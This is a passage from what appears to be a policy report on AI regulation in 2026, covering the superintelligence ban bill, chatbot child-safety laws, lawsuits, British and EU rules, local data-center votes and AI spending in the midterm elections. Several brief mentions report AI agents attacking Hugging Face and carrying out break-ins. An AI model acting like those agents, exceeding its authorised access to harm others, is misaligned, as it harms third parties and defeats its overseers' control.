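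The weeks of alarm produced speeches, briefings and new bills, but no federal law. The November elections changed who would control Congress from January 2027. The same president could still veto its bills, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

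The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the federal bills that would do what the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. The announcement came five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted it. Sanders pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

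In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors also quoted commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those commitments. In March, Sanders had already introduced a bill to halt data center construction until Congress passed an AI safety law, and its text cites both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement.

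The September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The United States regulates medicines in a similar way. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

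In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

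The first definition covers much more than the Future of Life Institute's, which requires AI to outperform people rather than match them. "A broad range" of tasks is also a weaker requirement than "most" or "essentially all" of them. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already met the first definition.

The bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian critic notes that the sponsors had said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description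 the bill would outlaw existing systems.

Supporters might accept that result, since they want development to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. But it means the bill goes further than its title suggests, and than many people who favor a ban on superintelligence might expect. The wording matters more because individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, for reckless as well as deliberate violations, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

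Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and said it might attract Republican votes. The September bill would be a poor model for this narrower bill because it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

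The bill had not become law by December 2026, despite the 68% support that Data for Progress found among likely voters. Letters and protests may have helped get the idea into a bill, but they have not yet led enough legislators to vote for it.

### Children, chatbots and fake images

Concern about AI has become binding law much more readily where people could point to children harmed by a product. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. Companies must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, tell users they are talking to a machine when they might think otherwise, and remind children to take breaks. Megan Garcia campaigned for the law after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide. People injured by a violation can sue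 the company themselves, without waiting for the attorney general.

New York has also enacted chatbot rules. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 more bills to protect children from technology, according to a photo caption in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). Even Congress has acted on a related harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409–2 after teenage victims spoke publicly about fake nude pictures of themselves.

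These laws show that public concern about AI can lead to enforceable rules, even under the same governor and president who resisted limits on frontier models. However, they govern what a company's products do to users and do not restrain AI development. A company can comply with all of them while training a more capable model. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the company could rule out certain foreseeable harms.

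### Lawsuits and investigations

State attorneys general and federal agencies can also act by enforcing existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states sued in October. The eight states alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns frontier development more directly. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

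The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. No developer has conceded as much in response to an open letter. But a court can usually act only on a harm or a broken promise that someone can prove, so legal action is better suited to cases about chatbots and break-ins than to the risk of a future superintelligence. None of these cases had limited the training of frontier models by early December.

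### Britain's missing bill and Europe's shrinking law

Campaigners in Britain have been asking the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, the government repeated a softer version of the pledge in July 2024 but then put off legislating. By December 2026 it had not passed an AI bill.

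ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, has tried to revive the promise by persuading lawmakers one at a time. Its staff write to members of Parliament, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to support a short public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 members of the two houses had signed by December 2025. Getting them to sign a warning about superintelligence is a considerable achievement for a small group, since many of them had probably never discussed the subject. The campaign has moved opinion in Parliament but has not produced a law. Parliament has more than 1,400 members, most of the signers were not ministers, and the government controls most of the time for debating bills.

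Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers go beyond disclosure and anything in American law, but they do not cap training.

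The Act's history also counts against the view that containment needs a movement. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators settled the rules for powerful models in December 2023. Experts and advocacy groups lobbied for those rules, but protests about AI were just beginning, and no mass movement demanded the rules. The Act is containment in Suleyman's broad sense, and officials achieved it largely by themselves.

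Keeping the law intact has been harder. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the EU in an open letter to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. That November the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and to lighten some requirements for smaller firms. More than 100 civil society groups and unions objected. The delay moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 but left the duties for frontier developers in place.

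An open letter with a few dozen signers thus preceded a pause in a law, though not in AI development. Delays in the technical standards that firms needed to comply also helped the companies, as did the Trump administration's pressure on Europe to loosen its technology rules.

### Demands and results

| Demand | Who pressed for it | Outcome by December 2026 | Binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability, audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases in California (SB 1047) | Safety groups, SAG-AFTRA, Musk | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | None |
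| Published safety frameworks and incident reports in California (SB 53) | Wiener, safety groups, the governor's expert group | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, plus fines for companies that break their own frameworks |
| Limits on risky releases in New York (RAISE Act) | Bores, Gounardes, safety groups | Hochul signed it after removing the limits | Disclosure, enforceable from January 2027 |
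| No federal ban on state AI laws | State officials, child-safety groups, unions, some conservatives | The Senate removed the ban 99–1; Trump later ordered agencies to challenge state laws | States can still legislate, but the vote created no rule |
| Federal testing or kill switches | Members of both parties | Congress passed neither | None |
| A ban on superintelligence and a pause | Sanders, Casar, some AI company employees | Congress did not pass the bill | None |
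| Protection from harmful chatbots and fake intimate images | Parents, victims, child-safety groups | California, New York and Congress passed laws | Limits on products and their use, not on development |
| Penalties for unsafe AI under existing law | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission | Lawsuits and investigations continue | None yet on frontier training |
| Binding rules for the most powerful AI in Britain | ControlAI, more than 100 parliamentarians | The government has not passed its promised bill | None |
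| A delay to the EU's AI Act | European companies, the Trump administration | The EU postponed its high-risk rules | Weaker for now, but frontier duties remain |

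## Local votes and permits against data centers

While Congress failed to pass a law on frontier AI, town councils, county boards and local voters made enforceable decisions against data centers, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. No company in the United States needs a permit to start a training run, but a developer who wants to build a large data center usually needs a local board to approve the land use, and may also need a water supply, a grid connection and state environmental permits. This gives opponents a named official to persuade and often a public hearing to attend. Local officials also have to answer to local voters at the next election.

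Residents can also easily see how a data center would affect them. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and residents worry that the utility will make all its customers pay for the new power lines. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, said of that cost (Fortune, 2026). Heatmap Pro, which tracks energy projects and data centers, found that opponents raised water use in more than 40% of the contested proposals it reviewed, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Energy use, electricity prices and noise also came up often.

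Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in early 2026. For comparison, PauseAI US had about 30 local groups that year.

### From proposal to vote in Janesville

General Motors ran a factory in Janesville, Wisconsin, from 1919 to 2008, and the city now owns the site. By February 2026 the city council was considering a plan from the developer Viridian Partners to put 11 data center buildings there, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. The campus would have cost about $8 billion and used 800 megawatts, somewhat less than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

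Opponents organized as No Janesville Data Center and proposed a citizens' initiative, a local measure that residents put on the ballot by collecting signatures. Their measure requires a citywide vote on any development of the site that costs more than $450 million, and if voters reject a plan, the next one needs a new referendum. Voters approved the measure on November 3, 2026. Developers can still propose a data center in Janesville, but a project covered by the measure needs approval from voters as well as the council.

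In April voters in Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000, gave themselves a say over tax incentives for large projects. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described it as apparently the first such municipal vote in the country. In August the supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for the La Osa data center, according to *Arizona county rejects proposed La Osa data center* (Graziano, 2026). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1,400 megawatts, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

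### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures against data centers that passed and 13 in favor that failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. Bonatesta and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) both count 21 measures in Ohio.

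The 40 results differ greatly in force:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers completely | 5 |
| Banned some data centers, such as large ones | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused to rezone land, allow a site or uphold terms for a developer | 6 |
| Gave non-binding advice against data centers | 9 |

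Mahoney (2026) wrote in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned data centers or halted all planned ones. This overstates the results, because nine of the votes were only advisory and several others set conditions. There were also fewer places than measures, since Wilmington, Ohio, alone voted on four.

Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Residents are most likely to organize one where a data center has already made people angry, so we can't infer from the results how an average town would vote. But in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, so opposition extends beyond towns with a proposal.

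Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests earlier in 2026. As recently as August, Ballotpedia had counted only eight local measures certified for the whole year.

### Moratoria from towns to Congress

By August, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives a much higher figure, perhaps because it is more recent or includes milder measures.

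Many local votes against data centers impose moratoria, which give officials time to write zoning rules. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several that began before any developer had applied. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, stopped data center construction for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, where water is short, did so through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota.

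Governors have been less consistent. In Maine, Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium, and opponents in several states then turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order instead, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026). Her July 14 order stopped state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country, and Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion. Hochul had previously removed the limits on risky AI models from the RAISE Act.

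Texas mattered more because developers plan to build so much there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new grid connections for data centers until the state's grid operator completed an audit, and in September he told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him in November, had also promised a moratorium.

The bill that Sanders introduced in March, and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House, would impose a national data center moratorium. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for one in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A week later the idea still had few supporters in Congress, and the committee was preparing to vote on data center energy bills that did not include it (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026,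 *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

Support for the national moratorium bill had grown by November 17, when the campaign group Food & Water Watch held a press conference outside the Capitol. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) lists among the backers Chellie Pingree of Maine, two newly elected members, and Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee. President Trump, whose administration promotes data center construction, could veto the bill even if the new Congress passed it.

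### The case for building

According to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), supporters argue that data centers bring economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base. Property tax on billions of dollars' worth of buildings and equipment can fund schools in a county with few other large taxpayers. Some technology firms also say that data centers can hold electricity prices down. This is possible if a data center helps pay for power lines and plants that other customers would otherwise pay for alone, but it depends on the rates regulators set.

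Building trades unions have a direct interest in data center construction because a large campus can employ electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers for several years. Critics point out that few people work in a data center once it opens, but union members can move on to the next project as long as developers keep building. A moratorium would therefore threaten their livelihoods, but not those of the nurses who support the "freeze AI" campaign, and the labor movement is divided.

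The tax argument is weaker where governments have exempted data centers from taxes to attract them. Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales tax exemptions for the largest ones. But she paused construction to get better terms for it, and her announcement, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, promises a framework that would help localities get millions of dollars from new development.

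### How much opponents have stopped

Estimates of the value of blocked projects depend on what researchers count. Data Center Watch, a research project on local opposition, includes projects that are only delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* give its figures for the first two quarters. The firm Relae counts only projects that community pushback stopped, as does Heatmap Pro, which surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news. Relae's figures appear in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), and Heatmap Pro's in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

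| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Canceled | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Canceled | At least $260 billion |

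Heatmap Pro's third-quarter total is twice Relae's, although both exclude projects that were only delayed. Heatmap News says its figures are probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The figures could also overstate the effect of opposition, since a developer that cancels after protests may do so because it lacks power, money or customers. Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, so the cause is fairly clear in those 11 cases. Developers withdrew the other five.

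### Whether this means less AI

The share of data center construction that has been canceled depends heavily on how construction is measured. The $260 billion in canceled projects is nearly a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to invest in data centers and AI in 2026, but developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years. It is only about 5% of the $4.73 trillion in data centers that Industrial Info Resources counts as planned across the country. That total is inflated, because the proposals in Texas alone would need 474 gigawatts, roughly five times the peak demand on the state's main grid, and developers can't build them all.

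Electricity is a better measure of how much computing the country has lost. In 2025, after local opposition, developers canceled at least 25 projects that would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. S&P Global expected demand from American data centers to rise by 28% in 2026, or about 18 gigawatts, to 82.3 gigawatts. The 2025 cancellations therefore equaled about a quarter of the growth expected in 2026. By September, the projects canceled in 2026 had more than twice the dollar value of those canceled in 2025. If the cost per gigawatt was similar, the 2026 cancellations would have removed at least nine gigawatts of planned demand, or about half of the growth expected that year.

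Some of those projects might never have opened anyway. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due to open in 2026 would be late because of power constraints, grid equipment shortages and opposition (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Of the 16 gigawatts planned worldwide for the year, only 5 were under construction, according to Latitude Media. When equipment is this scarce, stopping one project can free up transformers and chips for another.

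Opponents have not stopped some of the largest sites for frontier AI. Stanciuc reported that in November builders were working on Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt site in Texas meant mostly for Anthropic. It would use more power than all 25 projects canceled in 2025 combined. An AI developer that runs short of capacity can also shift computers from serving customers to training, so a shortage might raise the price of chatbots before it delayed a new model.

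Developers can often build elsewhere when a city turns them down. Tucson's city council voted in August 2025 against annexing the site of a data center called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and carried on outside the city limits. Cree (2026), in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*, reported that crews were working there by July 2026 and that a local recycling business stopped selling them water after a public backlash. Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, approved a 120-day moratorium on data centers by 3–2 in September, according to Casanova (2026), in *Pima County supervisors approve data center moratorium*. But Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish*, reported in December that the project was still due to be finished in 2028.

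In November SpaceX proposed a data center in neighboring Cochise County that would be the largest in Arizona (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). There is no evidence that Pima's moratorium sent the company there, but opponents now have to win another vote in another county. *Elon Musk’s Colossus 3 AI data center faces Cochise County vote* (Steller, 2026) describes a familiar choice between gaining jobs and tax revenue and conserving power and water.

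Relocation will become harder if whole states close to data centers. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity because developers design the largest proposed sites for training and running AI. Even a successful move can delay a company by months. A national moratorium would prevent relocation within the United States, though companies could still build abroad.

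### Less AI or lower bills

The conditions for ending a moratorium are a good guide to its supporters' aims. Hochul's order lasts up to a year, ending sooner if New York puts rules in place to protect electricity customers and the environment. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, as quoted in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas had laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Neither condition depends on how capable or dangerous an AI model is.

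The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is different because it would let construction resume only after Congress had passed an AI safety law. It would turn anger about data centers into pressure for rules on AI. But its supporters stress different dangers. At the November press conference, McGovern accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", while Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid, air and water.

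Many opponents probably dislike both AI and higher bills, and a canceled project has the same effect on computing whatever their reasons. The reasons matter more when a developer offers a compromise. A company that built its own power plant, used little water and paid generous local taxes would address many of the residents' objections without agreeing to any limit on the models it trained there.

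## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, while towns in ten states voted on data centers. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins. AI groups had spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms because the winners would decide whether Congress finally passed a law on frontier AI.

### How the money is meant to work

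A super PAC buys its own advertisements for or against candidates. Defeating one member of Congress changes one vote out of 535. The larger purpose is to influence the legislators who keep their seats. If a legislator sponsors an AI bill and then loses after an expensive attack ad campaign, colleagues may avoid sponsoring one without the super PAC spending anything against them. This works as long as those colleagues believe the ads caused the loss, whether or not that is true.

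The AI groups copied their method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favor regulation, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. When the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat that year, Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately.

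Fairshake also makes small contributions to candidates who are almost certain to win. The writer Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) that these contributions reward loyalty and raise the group's win rate, which makes it look more powerful than it is. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A super PAC's win rate is therefore a poor measure of its power unless safe seats are excluded.

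### The two networks and their funders

Leading the Future, the main industry network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. It wants a single, light federal law that would preempt the states. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

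Public First launched a few months later to counter it, and also has an arm for each party. It wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit in the network, Gage reports, and Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money.

Two newer groups argue, in more populist terms, that the problem is who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending in October. Its leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups focus on defeating candidates they consider too close to the industry.

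Anthropic's funding makes it harder to treat Public First as a citizens' cause. Most Americans want more AI regulation, but popular pressure has to come from outside the AI companies, and Anthropic is one of the companies the rules would govern. It could benefit from a law requiring practices it already follows and its competitors do not. A network that depends on Anthropic's money also has little reason to campaign for a law that would stop Anthropic from training its next model.

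Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, according to Sledge. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff and issue campaigns, other donors' money can go to elections instead. Guardrails Alliance has a milder version of this problem. It accepts donations from people who work in the AI industry, though it says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

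Still, Public First's donors may sincerely want rules that would bind their own employer. Nobody else was ready to match Leading the Future's spending, and without money from people in the industry, candidates who favored AI regulation would have had much less help against the industry's ads.

### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, was one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat so safely Democratic that the party's June primary effectively decides the winner. He was an obvious target for a network that wanted to discourage state AI laws.

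According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, based on federal campaign finance records. The higher figures may include allied groups, such as one funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. By either count, AI groups spent a large part of their midterm money on this race.

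Bores lost on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher. The result gave Leading the Future the example it wanted, a legislator who had written an AI law and then failed to reach Congress. But money alone can't explain the defeat, because his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his voters were not rejecting regulation, and the industry would still get a supporter of regulation in Congress. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October Lasher had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

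The campaign also drew attention to the industry's spending. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), published the day after the primary, industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Sledge suggested that this one race may have pushed the industry to avoid public attention. He calculated that by October 29 only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

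Leading the Future's donors also had doubts. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating. The network reported no new donations from July through September. It even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the bill to require a kill switch in powerful models. Hashim and Irwin say the network declined because it misread voters, who wanted regulation even more after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The OpenAI employees' objections are another case of people inside the laboratories adding to outside pressure.

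### How much the AI groups spent

The best-known spending figure for the midterms, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It is about three times what the AI groups spent, because most of the money came from the crypto industry. Other published totals are lower because they cover only part of the cycle, some of the groups, or certain kinds of spending.

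| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI super PACs together |
| About $80 million | White | The same total without $170 million from crypto |
| $79 million | Stan, using White's tracker | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate contests |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI super PACs' direct spending for or against candidates, as of November 6 |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
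| $28.4 million | Hashim and Irwin | Leading the Future and its affiliates, to mid-October |

The AI groups therefore spent between $70 million and $80 million, about two-thirds of it in primaries. The remaining difference between the $72.3 million and the $79 million probably comes from which groups each tracker counts as AI groups. White, for example, describes You Can Push Back as funded by a crypto billionaire but working mainly for AI regulation.

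Safety and populist groups outspent the industry side. Gage attributes $44.4 million to them and $27.9 million to groups that favor light regulation. The second figure looks slightly too low, since Hashim and Irwin had counted more than that for Leading the Future alone three weeks earlier. But even a few million dollars more would leave the supporters of regulation well ahead. Curi (2026) had noted the shift by October 14 in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

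### The results in safe and competitive seats

According to White, crypto and AI super PACs won every race that their candidates were sure to win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The table shows how the AI groups did in the more closely watched races, using results from Gage and White.

| Group | Candidates it backed who won | Candidates it backed who lost |
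|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida 25th) | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina 1st) |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group | None | Susan Collins (R, Maine Senate), Mike Rogers (R, Michigan Senate), Ashley Hinson (R, Iowa Senate), Roger Marshall (R, Kansas Senate) |
| Public First | Four Democrats, including Scott Wiener (California 11th), and Senator Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska) | Four Republicans, in Texas (two), Alabama and Florida |

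*Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance are not in the table because they mainly opposed candidates. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's.*

Leading the Future's record in competitive seats depends on which races count. Gage lists three, all defeats, but the group's $509,000 for Buckhout, one of the three, went to her primary campaign. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina Senate race. The network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million there, depending on the count, on Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Republicans had long held.

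The populist groups' "11 for 11" record, the most impressive on its face, counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 Republican House seats. Husted lost even though the crypto industry had spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate. Gage herself warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

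Public First's results also suggest that party mattered more than AI. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, although it had chosen both for their support for AI safety. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported the Republican, the reverse of the usual pattern, and the Democrat won.

A few races are better evidence because a swing against Republicans can't explain them. Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, who lost to a progressive. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* calls the race an "AI proxy battle". Wiener, who wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills, won a House seat in heavily Democratic San Francisco. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. His victory and Bores's defeat suggest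 that politicians who write AI laws can still win higher office, though it isn't guaranteed. That weakens the deterrent Leading the Future had hoped to create, but the network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### Whether AI decided votes

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as crucial to their choice or a major influence on it. That result is compatible with what Hashim concluded the morning after the election in *Transformer*, an AI policy publication: AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

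One reason is that voters could call several issues crucial or major. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more of them cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI. Far fewer voters choose AI when they can name only one issue. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%, its founder told a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In NBC's own poll in October, only 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

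A voter could, without contradiction, name the cost of living as the most important issue and call data centers a major factor, because data centers might raise electricity bills. In *Was this the AI election?* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford argue that AI contributed to wider concerns about jobs, electricity prices and corruption, all of which favored Democrats. An exit poll can't show how much of that concern was due to AI.

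An issue can also matter to people without changing how they vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. AI could have decided an election only by changing whom people voted for or whether they voted, and the exit polls did not measure that.

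Voters also can't use an issue to choose between candidates who agree on it. Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia that Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Texas Governor Greg Abbott had already acted against data centers, and he still lost. Abbott's decision is better evidence of popular pressure than his defeat, because he changed a policy before anyone had voted.

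Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), so their strategists evidently thought the subject would help. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that the Democrats who featured data centers most tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that the ads did little to set Democrats apart because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Candidates in harder races might also have been more willing to try a new message, in which case the ads did not cause the weaker results.

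The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a poll for the campaign group Climate Power, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage could have added to their margins, but voters disliked Republicans on many other subjects. The poll concerned data centers, not the training of more capable models, so it provides little evidence about support for restraint.

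### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Most bills need a simple majority in the House, but in the Senate 60 of 100 senators usually have to vote to end debate before a bill can pass. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. If all 56 supported an AI bill, they would still need four Republican senators to pass it.

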